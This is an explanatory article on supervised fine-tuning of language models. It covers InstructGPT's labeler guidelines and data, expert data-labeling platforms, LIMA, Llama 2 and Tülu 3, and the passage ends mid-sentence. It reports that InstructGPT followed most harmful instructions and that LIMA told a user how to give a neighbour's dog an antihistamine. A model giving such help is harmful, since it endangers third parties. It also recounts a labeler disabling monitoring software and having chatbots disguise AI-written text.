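# Supervised fine-tuning on human-written assistant replies: the data, the training run and the cost

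## What a base model lacks and what the second training stage adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the second stage in training a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge and produces a base model that can continue a piece of text. But the base model makes a poor assistant, and may well respond to a question with more questions. In SFT, developers train it further on a collection of prompts, each paired with a good reply, until it produces similar replies. In the method's original form, people write the example replies by hand.

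### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks from a fixed list. In his talk *State of GPT* (2023), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a list of 100,277 tokens, and "hello world" is two tokens. The model's input is a sequence of ID numbers, one per token.

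Those numbers pass through a very large formula, which also contains adjustable numbers called parameters. The formula guesses which token comes next by giving every token on the list a probability. In his video lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), Karpathy compares the parameters to the knobs on a DJ set. Changing them changes the guess for the same input. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Before training, the parameters are set at random, so the guesses are random too.

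Training sets the model's parameters through many small corrections. One of Karpathy's examples is a web page header containing the words "Viewing Single Post". The training program gives the model the text up to and including "Single", and the model might then give "Post" a 3% probability of coming next and "Direction" 4%. The page already contains the correct next word, so nobody has to label it. The program uses calculus to work out which direction to change each parameter to make "Post" more likely, then changes them all slightly at once, which is called a gradient step. If the model were given the same text again, it might give "Post" 4% and "Direction" 2%.

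Each training step improves the model very little, so pretraining repeats the step many times. Karpathy demonstrated this by retraining GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in a run scheduled for 32,000 steps. Each step processed about a million tokens and took about seven seconds. After 20 steps, the model's output still looked random. After about 420, a little over 1% of the run, phrases had begun to make sense, but sentences had not. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. FineWeb takes up 44 terabytes, which would nearly fit on a single hard drive.

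The finished model writes text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. The parameters no longer change. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can lead to quite different continuations.

### What a base model does with a question

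Nothing in pretraining requires a base model to answer a question. The model continues a question as it would any other text, in a way that resembles the pages it trained on. On some of those pages an answer follows the question, but others are lists of questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes base models' tendency to respond to questions with more questions to such lists.

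Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Jeremy Kahn that if GPT-3, the company's base model of 2020, is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with similar requests to explain climate change and the big bang (*OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, 2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives similar examples. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. When asked the purpose of a list in some computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options without indicating which was right. The team chose these prompts to illustrate this behaviour but did not hand-pick the outputs, and GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.

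A base model can answer a question, but not reliably. When Karpathy typed "what is 2+2" into the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, the first continuation more or less answered and then drifted into philosophy. He tried twice more and got two other digressions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the same base model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, responded to the same words with two sentences on Bush and his terms of office.

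At least in these cases, the base model already has the knowledge it needs. The Llama base model can recite long stretches of Wikipedia's article on zebras when given the first sentence. It completes a list of the top ten landmarks in Paris if the prompt starts one. After ten English words with their Korean translations, it translated an eleventh. Each prompt presented the request as a document whose natural continuation was the desired answer.

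Karpathy asked ChatGPT to write a prompt that would make a base model behave like an assistant. The prompt looks like a web page. It starts with a description of a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable, helpful AI assistant, followed by a few complete exchanges. At the end, Karpathy added a question from the human about why the sky is blue. The base model continued with the assistant's reply, a sound explanation based on Rayleigh scattering, the scattering of sunlight by the air. It then made up the human's next question as well. When Karpathy entered the sky question without the rest of the page, the model produced more questions.

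The made-up question shows that the model was completing a document containing both speakers' lines, rather than taking one side of a conversation. Still, it produced a usable answer about the sky without any assistant training, so the base model must already have a good part of what an assistant needs. It lacks the habit of answering without an elaborate prompt and of stopping when the answer is done.

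A carefully written prompt improves a base model's output, but SFT improves it more, at least for a model of GPT-3's generation. Ouyang and colleagues asked paid labelers to judge outputs on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Plain GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen set of worked examples in front of each prompt did clearly better, and GPT-3 after SFT did better still.

Some newer base models answer questions even without the second training stage. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put 500 mathematics questions to several base models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, classify each output as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the text, regardless of the answer's quality. When given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered least often. Framing the question as a conversation between a user and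 an assistant raised the rate for the DeepSeek and Llama models. The Qwen2.5 base models, from Alibaba, answered 100% of the time without this framing. For one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding it lowered the average score on five mathematics tests from 38.2 to 0.0.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba mixed question-and-answer text into the pretraining data, which would make these models "SFT-like" before any SFT. This is a hypothesis about another organization's data, and the evidence comes from mathematics questions, which are a narrow sample. But it is consistent with how base models work, since a model that continues text as its training pages did will answer questions if enough of those pages consist of a question followed by its answer.

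### The same algorithm on different data

In SFT, developers replace the internet text with conversations and continue training the base model. Labelers write the reply that an ideal assistant would give to each prompt. Apart from the data, training is the same as in pretraining, with what Karpathy calls "the exact same algorithm, the exact same everything".

Suppose a prompt in the collection is "What is 2+2?" and the ideal reply is "2+2 is 4". The program feeds the prompt to the model, which predicts the next token. A gradient step then makes the first token of the reply a little more likely and the alternatives, such as the start of another question, a little less likely. The program does the same for every later token of the reply. A single example has little effect, but the only thing that thousands of examples on all sorts of subjects have in common is a user's request followed by a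 helpful answer, and the parameters come to reflect that pattern.

The examples also deal with the made-up question. Special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, so the model learns to produce an end marker once the reply is complete, and the chat software can stop there and wait for the user. (The markers are usually new tokens that the model never met in pretraining, so "the exact same everything" is a slight exaggeration. But the rule for correcting the parameters really is the same one: Lambert likewise describes SFT as next-token prediction on carefully made data that contains only the question-and-answer format.)

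Developers shape the assistant's behavior through the replies they include in the training data, not by writing rules of conduct into the program. If they want it to be friendly, they include friendly replies, and if they want it to turn down certain requests, they include refusals. Karpathy calls this programming by example.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works only if the model extends the pattern beyond its examples, since no collection can cover everything people will ask. Karpathy says that a question from the collection may produce something close to the labeler's own reply, while an unfamiliar question produces a reply in the same spirit. He suggests thinking of the output as a simulation of the sort of person the company hired to write replies. Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that the pattern does extend. More than 96% of their training prompts were in English, but their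 finished model still followed instructions in other languages, though it sometimes answered in English. It also handled questions about code more reliably than GPT-3. That model had been through later training stages too, so these results can't be attributed to SFT alone.

It is a matter of interpretation how much of this ability is new and how much the base model already had. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the whole procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. The sky-is-blue demonstration also points to existing ability.

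### Where SFT sits in the order of training

Ouyang and colleagues used this procedure to build InstructGPT from GPT-3, and their work made it standard. About 40 contractors wrote ideal replies for SFT and ranked the model's outputs for the later stages. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Everything that happens after the base model is finished goes by the name of post-training, and SFT is normally its first part. In the order that Lambert sets out, two stages follow:

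- Preference training moves the model towards the replies that people rank higher, often by way of a reward model, a second model that learns from the rankings to predict which reply people would prefer.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards has the model try problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and strengthens whatever led to correct attempts.

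InstructGPT also used RL, but there the score came from the reward model. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, describes pretraining, SFT and RL from human feedback as the stable recipe until the start of that year, when developers added RL on checkable problems. Many developers also include "mid-training" on higher-quality text towards the end of pretraining, which Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, identifies as the main focus of work in 2024. SFT is not strictly necessary. DeepSeek made an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to its base model.

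Karpathy's lecture compares the usual order of training stages to a school textbook. Most of the book is exposition, which corresponds to pretraining. Then come worked solutions, where an expert shows how to do a problem from start to finish, which correspond to SFT. The practice problems at the end of the chapter, with only the final answers in the back of the book, correspond to RL.

Karpathy also says in the lecture that pretraining can take roughly three months on many thousands of computers, while post-training, by which he means SFT on conversations here, is typically much shorter, "like three hours, for example". He explains that conversations written by hand amount to far less text than the internet provides, and since the algorithm is the same, less text means a shorter run. He doesn't tie either figure to a particular model, and he gives the three hours only as an example. The claim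 can still be tested, because some developers have published how much text and computing each stage took.

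## How people write and check the ideal replies

Hand-written collections are small because people have to produce them one reply at a time. The developer first has to decide what a good reply looks like, collect prompts and find labelers, and someone has to check the replies once they are written. InstructGPT is the best documented case, since Ouyang and colleagues published details of nearly every step, including the average length of a reply and how the labelers felt about the job. Current practice is harder to describe because the companies that supply training data bind their workers to secrecy, so much of the evidence comes from journalists and from workers who won't give their real names.

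### Guidelines

OpenAI wanted its model's replies to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues published the definitions its labelers used. A helpful reply follows the user's intention and gets the task done. It uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. It also doesn't invent context unless the task calls for it. If someone wants a polite reply to an email, the model shouldn't make up a prior engagement, but it can invent some details for an email to Socrates.

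A truthful reply is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary, for instance, should contain only what is in the original text. If a question rests on a false assumption, such as why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should correct the assumption rather than say "It's not totally clear." A harmless reply doesn't hurt people, property, the environment or important institutions, so it shouldn't demean particular groups, add sex or violence that the user didn't ask for, or give bad real-world advice.

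These definitions come from the instructions for the final evaluation, when labelers judged the outputs of finished models. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy mistakenly presents the same page as the instructions for writing the ideal replies. The mistake matters because OpenAI reversed the priorities between the two jobs. Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data. In the final evaluation, they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about".

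So the team trained the model to one standard and tested it against another. They explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have required labelers to write replies refusing some requests. But how much a model should refuse depends on where a customer uses it, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests too. The team left the problem for later work. As a result, the finished model followed most harmful instructions, and when a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, its output was more toxic than that of a GPT-3 model of the same size. The ideal replies probably had little effect either way, because only 0.9% of the prompts in the SFT training set carried a "sensitive content" tag, compared with 6.9% of those for the reward model.

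Truthfulness and harmlessness usually ranked above helpfulness in the evaluation, but labelers could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless output if it was much more helpful and not about something high-stakes, like medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

The researchers kept changing the instructions as they learned which parts confused people. Early on, labelers had to say whether each output was "potentially harmful". The researchers replaced that question because it required too much guessing about how someone might use the text. The new questions were narrower, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. All 19 labelers who answered a later survey agreed that the instructions were clear, but they were fewer than half of the team,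 and satisfied workers may have been more willing to respond.

Guidelines have since become much longer. Karpathy says they usually run to hundreds of pages and that labelers have to study them professionally. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar public document, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI settles conflicts with a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by who gave them, whereas labelers in 2022 had to weigh three qualities. The document also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as a goal, which was not among the three in 2022.

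OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec, but labelers don't necessarily work from it directly. A company can turn such a document into instructions for labelers or use it in training without them, and the public version may leave out details. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". It also says that the Spec is partly a target and that OpenAI's models don't yet follow it perfectly.

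### Prompts

The prompts should resemble what people will actually ask. At the beginning OpenAI had few suitable ones, because customers of the original GPT-3 didn't often send it plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had labelers make up prompts of three kinds:

- Plain prompts could be about anything, as long as the tasks were varied.
- Few-shot prompts consisted of an instruction together with several worked examples. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with a set of tweets each marked "Positive" or "Negative".
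- User-based prompts followed the uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants' privacy, one labeler first turned the applications into vague descriptions of tasks, and others wrote prompts from those.

OpenAI used this material to train the first InstructGPT model, which it released as a beta in early 2021. Customers then began sending the model instructions, which OpenAI could collect as prompts. It took them only from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where users saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took no more than about 200 from any one organization, and filtered out personal information.

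Even so, labelers wrote most of the prompts in the SFT training set, 11,295 compared with 1,430 from customers. The labelers' prompts were less varied than you might expect from their number, because the team built several training examples from each few-shot instruction. Suppose a labeler writes the tweet instruction with five tweets and their answers. The team can show the model four of the answered tweets and ask for the fifth answer. Repeating this for each of the other tweets makes five examples in total, all from one task and five one-word answers.

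The resulting prompts varied widely. About 27% included text for the model to base its answer on, 18% gave the start of something to continue, and a quarter set an explicit condition, such as a length limit. These categories overlap, and the team didn't tag every prompt for every category. Ouyang and colleagues also give fictional examples modelled on real requests. One asks for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. Another sets up a chatbot named Marv, who answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically. A labeler who got that prompt would have had to write a sarcastic reply because the user wanted one.

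### Choosing the labelers

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Some prompts would be about sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who would recognize these prompts and handle them well. They scored candidates in four ways.

First, candidates marked which texts in a set were sensitive, meaning likely to stir up strong negative feelings. Second, they ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own, and the cutoff on each test was about 75% agreement. Third, in the test closest to the actual job, candidates wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7, looking for an average of about 6. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able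 to judge sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team with broad coverage. None of the cutoffs was strict, and the final choice was subjective.

The researchers kept the team small so that they could work closely with people who did the job full time. They trained new labelers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three quarters were under 35. More than a third had a master's degree, but none had a doctorate.

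Even these labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time when they compared model outputs. Random picks between two outputs, with no ties, would agree about half the time. A second group of labelers, who had not gone through the screening and produced no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Often there is no single best reply, and two labelers who write from scratch will differ more than two who choose from the same short list.

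This makes the choice of labelers important. Ouyang and colleagues say their model learned the preferences of a particular set of people, not "human values" in general. The labelers wrote and ranked the replies, but the researchers also had a large influence because they wrote the instructions and ruled on difficult cases. Customers had some influence through the prompts they sent. They weren't a cross-section of the public either, because for most of the project OpenAI picked them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

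The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did, which suggests that the model did not just pick up the quirks of 40 individuals. But they came from the same two suppliers, so the result is weak evidence of how people elsewhere would have judged the model.

### Writing a reply

Before writing a reply, a labeler had to work out what the user wanted, and skipped the request if it was too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues note as a weakness that the labelers hadn't sent the prompts themselves and couldn't see what the replies were for. They could misread a request without finding out.

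Most of the replies were short. Replies to prompts written by labelers averaged 38 tokens, or about 28 words, and half of them had no more than 18 tokens. Replies to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, or about 66 words, though at least one had zero tokens. The few-shot prompts probably explain much of the difference, since they contain a lot of text and often need only a word or two in reply. The labeler-written prompts averaged 437 tokens, more than ten times as long as their replies. Multiplying the average reply lengths by the number of examples, including those set aside for validation, gives a total of about 623,000 tokens, or around 470,000 words.

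As an example, the guidelines can be applied to a reply to the question "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" The finished InstructGPT model produced the weak draft, which Ouyang and colleagues printed as an example of its mistakes. In almost 160 words, the model wrote that there is "no clear answer", but that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and others connect it with refuelling the body. It added that no hard evidence supports these theories and that people must decide for themselves why eating socks matters to them.

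A labeler who corrected this draft might end up with the following reply (an illustration, not taken from OpenAI's data):

> It isn't. You don't need to eat anything after meditating, and swallowing socks is dangerous because the fabric can choke you or block your gut. If you're hungry, ordinary food is fine.

| Weak draft | Corrected reply | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts that there is a need to eat socks | Denies it in the first two words | Correct a false premise, don't hedge |
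| Cites unnamed experts and their theories | Leaves them out | Don't make up facts |
| Leaves sock-eating to personal choice | Warns of choking and blockage | Don't give bad real-world advice |
| Almost 160 words | 33 words | Don't give long or rambling answers |

The corrected reply is about 44 tokens long, which is normal for this collection. Not every labeler would accept its last sentence. The user never mentioned being hungry, and the guidelines discourage assuming extra context, so a strict labeler might cut it, while another might keep it as a helpful guess at what the user needs. Almost every reply leaves room for small disagreements like this.

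Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model accepted the false premise because few of its training prompts contained one. They attribute the model's habit of hedging partly to their own instructions, which told labelers to reward modesty about what one knows. Labelers may have rewarded hedged answers even when a plain one was available, and the reward model then learned to do the same. The instruction was sensible, but the model hedged even on questions as simple as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin.

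For quality control, the team seems to have relied mostly on picking good writers and staying in touch with them. Usually only one contractor ranked each set of outputs, to save money. The researchers acknowledge that having more contractors rank each set would have shown where they disagreed, and so where no single model could suit everyone.

### Volunteers, employees and model drafts

OpenAI never released the InstructGPT data, and other groups have built public collections in different ways. OpenAssistant relied on internet volunteers. Karpathy shows an entry in which one person asked for a short introduction to the economics term "monopsony", with examples. The same person or someone else wrote the assistant's answer. The conversation could then continue, for example with a request to explain the term to a dog.

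Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the Dolly collection. Aya, a project led by the AI company Cohere's research lab, had volunteers from many countries write in their own languages, a range that a mostly English-speaking team of contractors could not have covered. No Robots, from the AI company Hugging Face, is closer to OpenAI's method because paid annotators wrote the replies.

Who writes the replies affects what ends up in the data. Volunteers write about what interests them, and a project has limited power to make them do dull tasks. Employees are easier to instruct, but they may share a profession and an employer's outlook. Paid contractors will write whatever the developer needs, including many variations on a routine task such as summarizing an email, but they have a reason to finish quickly.

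By early 2025, according to Karpathy, it had become "very rare" for people to write a whole reply themselves. More often, a model drafts the reply and a person edits it. He gives the example of UltraChat, a modern collection written mostly by models, though he believes (and isn't certain) that people were involved to some extent. Such collections can contain millions of conversations.

A labeler who writes a reply from scratch has to know the answer or look it up. Karpathy imagines one spending 20 minutes on the internet to choose five landmarks in Paris. Editing a model's draft takes a different skill, because the labeler has to notice what is wrong with a fluent answer. The mistake in the sock draft is easy to spot, but an editor who didn't know the subject could easily miss a similar one in a draft about an obscure medicine, with the same unnamed experts and balanced tone. Editors may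 also leave the model's style alone wherever it isn't wrong, and then the next model learns it.

### Experts and checklists

One answer to this problem is to hire people who know the subject. Tara Milutis, in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier and Micro1 that supply AI companies with programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

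Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, gives the most detailed account of the work, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. He found job advertisements for chefs, archivists, private investigators and police sergeants. One was for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain the jokes in clear, logical language. The workers he interviewed describe the process in similar terms, though they are not a representative sample and people with complaints may have been more eager to talk.

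Hiring has become largely automatic. At Mercor, every candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent that asks about their résumé. Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, reports that candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and that for some roles they first assess a model's replies in a written exercise. That exercise resembles OpenAI's screening in 2022. An interview alone is a weaker test, because talking about a field is a different skill from writing an ideal reply in it.

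A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people each wrote prompts, the chatbot's ideal response to each prompt, and a detailed checklist of what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. OpenAI's labelers had also written prompts and replies, but mostly only a few dozen words at a time.

The industry calls the checklist a rubric. Projects use rubrics because no program can check a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it can check code. Someone can use a rubric to score any number of new attempts at the same task, whereas an ideal reply is only one good answer, so the rubric is useful for reinforcement learning as well as for checking the ideal reply. On many projects the hand-written reply is now one of several items delivered together, and perhaps not the most valuable one.

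Sometimes different people handle each part of the package. Dzieza met workers who wrote rubrics and others who graded those rubrics. Some took a finished rubric and wrote the "golden output", the industry's term for an ideal reply. Others had to explain every step that led to it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model could learn to reason the same way. Many clients also want only prompts that their model can't yet handle, and workers spend hours looking for one. This gets harder as models improve. A man with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers.

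In the most elaborate projects, a team of consultants or lawyers first creates documents for an imaginary company. One team might produce a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts for a mining company that is thinking of going into data centers. A second team uses these files to find tasks that the model fails, then writes the rubrics and golden outputs.

Some people whom these companies recruit for their profession are given work that doesn't use it. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one journalist says her job for the data company Invisible Technologies was to anonymize images, label data and pick out incorrect language in Urdu and English. She found the work technical and very different from journalism.

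Checking is now more of a separate job than it was for InstructGPT. In an essay that Longreads (2026) excerpted, Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter who worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, describes waiting in line on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. AI companies also check how the data affects the model, which the workers never see. Dzieza explains that a company that finds its model weak in chemistry will pay for a batch of work by chemists, then pause the project while it tests the data's effect. It may then order more, change the instructions, or ask for organic chemists only.

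These pauses are part of why workers come and go so quickly, and that turnover probably makes the replies worse. OpenAI's contractors in 2022 worked full time and could ask questions of the researchers who had written the instructions. Mercor's workers usually don't know which company the data is for or how that company will use it. Several told Dzieza that their managers gave contradictory instructions. One, a television producer, asked for guidance and got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with advice to use his judgment. Mercor's spokesperson replied that this is project-based contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. That may be a fair answer about employment, but a labeler who has had two days with a long set of guidelines is still likely to apply them less well than one who has had six months.

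### Labelers who secretly use AI

Data companies strictly forbid their workers to use AI, according to Dzieza. A developer pays a data company for the knowledge of, say, a tax lawyer. If the lawyer pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer has paid for text that it could have generated itself for almost nothing and that may contain the mistakes it wanted to correct. Companies also worry about "model collapse", the gradual loss of quality when models train on the output of other models. Many replies do now start as model drafts, but when a developer sets up an editing project, it chooses the model and knows which parts a person has checked.

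The ban doesn't always work. A retail expert on a Mercor project had to find requests for business dashboards that a model would get wrong. Her managers cut the target time for each task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, gave her prompt to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so they couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, make it sound more human.

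Her example was a prompt rather than an ideal reply, and one person's story can't show how common the practice is. But employees of data companies told Dzieza that keeping out AI-written text was a constant battle, which suggests that many others do the same. The temptation must be at least as strong with replies, since chatbots are designed to write good answers to questions.

Reviewers and their employers have two main ways to look for AI use, and she got around both. One is to monitor the worker. Mercor uses a program called Insightful, which records activity on the worker's computer, times the work to the second, and prompts workers to confirm they are still working if they stop typing for a few minutes. But workers can turn it off. The television producer turned it off while he read his instructions, to make himself look faster, and when he ran over the target time he kept working unpaid.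 The recorded hours on such projects may therefore be too low, whether or not anyone uses AI.

The other way to detect chatbot use is to read the reply and look for a chatbot's style. This will catch people who paste in an answer unchanged. It works much less well against someone who has asked a second chatbot to disguise the first one's answer, and it can cast suspicion on honest workers, whose job is to write the way a polite and well-organized assistant would. A reviewer who knows the field has a better chance if they check the content. An invented source or a confident mistake is a reason to reject the reply whoever wrote it, and a labeler who is an expert should be able to explain how they arrived at the answer.

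## How many replies are needed, and why so few can suffice

Developers have made working assistants from as few as 1,000 example replies and from nearly a million. InstructGPT used about 12,700 training examples in its SFT stage. The numbers differ so much because developers use the replies to teach different things. A capable base model needs very few to learn an assistant's manner, but its scores in mathematics and some other skills can keep rising with more examples long after its manner has settled.

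### One thousand examples

The best-known small collection comes from *LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 prompt-reply pairs, with no preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards. They also called the resulting model LIMA.

They wrote 200 of the replies themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The other 750 came from websites: 400 answers from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 pieces of creative writing from a Reddit forum. From each Stack Exchange site they took the highest-scoring questions and their top answers, then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person or dependent on another answer. They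 wanted the prompts to cover many subjects and the replies to share one style.

LIMA's training set is larger than its 1,000 examples suggest. The wikiHow articles average 1,811 tokens, and all the replies total about 685,000 tokens, before the team trimmed the longest. InstructGPT's replies total about 623,000. LIMA therefore had slightly more reply text than InstructGPT, with less than a tenth as many examples.

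For the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's replies with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. These percentages include ties, so GPT-4 gave the better reply 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model the team had trained from the same base on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of model-written replies. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's replies themselves, rating half excellent and failing six.

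That is a remarkable result for 1,000 examples, but the test was mostly ordinary chatbot requests, such as parenting advice and recipes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that an unlucky sample can produce a weak reply. Its training set contained only 13 harmful or malicious prompts, with replies that partly or fully refused them. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

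The team also tested how much the quality, variety and number of examples matter, using a smaller LLaMA model whose helpfulness ChatGPT graded from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by half a point. They also beat wikiHow articles, which are just as well written but all answer "how to" questions, though the researchers point out that the two sites differ in other ways. Scores stayed flat when the team increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold.

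This last result shows only that more examples of the same kind didn't improve general helpfulness, as judged by one model. Examples of a kind that the collection lacked could still help a great deal. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations of more than one turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live chats. After the team added 30 such conversations and repeated the training, it failed on one of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

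### Why Meta stopped at 27,540

Meta came to a similar view while building its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the company had millions of examples from third parties, but many lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. Meta set them aside, paid its own suppliers for new ones, and got better results with far fewer examples. It stopped after 27,540, having decided that tens of thousands were enough.

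The decision rested partly on a check of 180 examples, in which Meta's researchers compared the human replies with samples from the model they had just fine-tuned. The model's replies were often just as good. If a labeler can't write a clearly better reply than the model, another written reply will do little to improve it, so Meta moved the effort to rankings and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta stopped at 27,540 written replies because it had a better use for its labelers, but a larger or more specialized set might still have helped.

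Data from different suppliers also led to markedly different models, so 27,540 replies from one company may be more or less useful than the same number from another.

### Nearly a million

Later open collections are much bigger. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, assembled 939,344 prompts for the SFT stage of Tülu 3 (*Tulu 3*, 2024). It followed much the same recipe for its OLMo 2 models (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). *mSFT* (2026), a study of training on mixed data, reports 939,334 SFT examples for the two smaller OLMo 2 models and 866,138 for the largest.

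People wrote only a small part of the Tülu 3 replies. No Robots and OpenAssistant, two of the hand-written collections, together supply fewer than 17,000 examples, under 2% of the total. Models such as GPT-4o wrote a large share of the rest. The subjects also differ from LIMA's. Mathematics makes up 36% of the examples and code another 15%, so more than half of the collection trains skills that LIMA's 300 test prompts hardly tested.

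When the team trained on samples of different sizes, the average score rose with sample size up to the full collection, with large gains on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell. The team stopped adding data there because it had set aside other prompts for preference training.

To find where the gains came from, the team ran a second set of experiments, removing one part of the collection at a time and retraining the 8-billion-parameter model. In the table, MATH is a set of harder competition problems, and IFEval checks whether a reply obeys exact instructions, such as a set number of paragraphs. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model to judge general chat, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. All scores are out of 100.

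| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 | 62.1 |
| Without mathematics | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 | 62.2 |
| Without "persona" data | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 | 62.4 |
| Without safety data | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 62.0 |
| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 | 61.0 |

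Mostly, each part of the training data improved the skill it was meant for and did not affect the others. The mathematics examples raised mathematics scores, the safety examples raised safety scores, and WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with GPT-4, raised the chat score. Scores on MMLU, which depend heavily on knowledge, barely changed whichever part the team removed.

The "persona" row is the most useful for anyone with a budget. To get varied prompts, the team had GPT-4o write them from the viewpoint of many imaginary people, such as a machine-learning researcher. About 220,000 of these examples were mathematics problems, two thirds of all the mathematics in the collection, and another 30,000 taught the model to follow exact instructions. Removing the persona data lowered the MATH score by 1.4 points and the IFEval score by 19, but did not lower the GSM8K score. The mathematics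 problems added little because the collection already had 114,000 others, while the instruction examples provided training that the rest of the collection lacked.

### Choosing replies at a fixed budget

Since examples differ so much in value, a developer would like to recognize the good ones before training. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four simple measures that a program can compute for any example:

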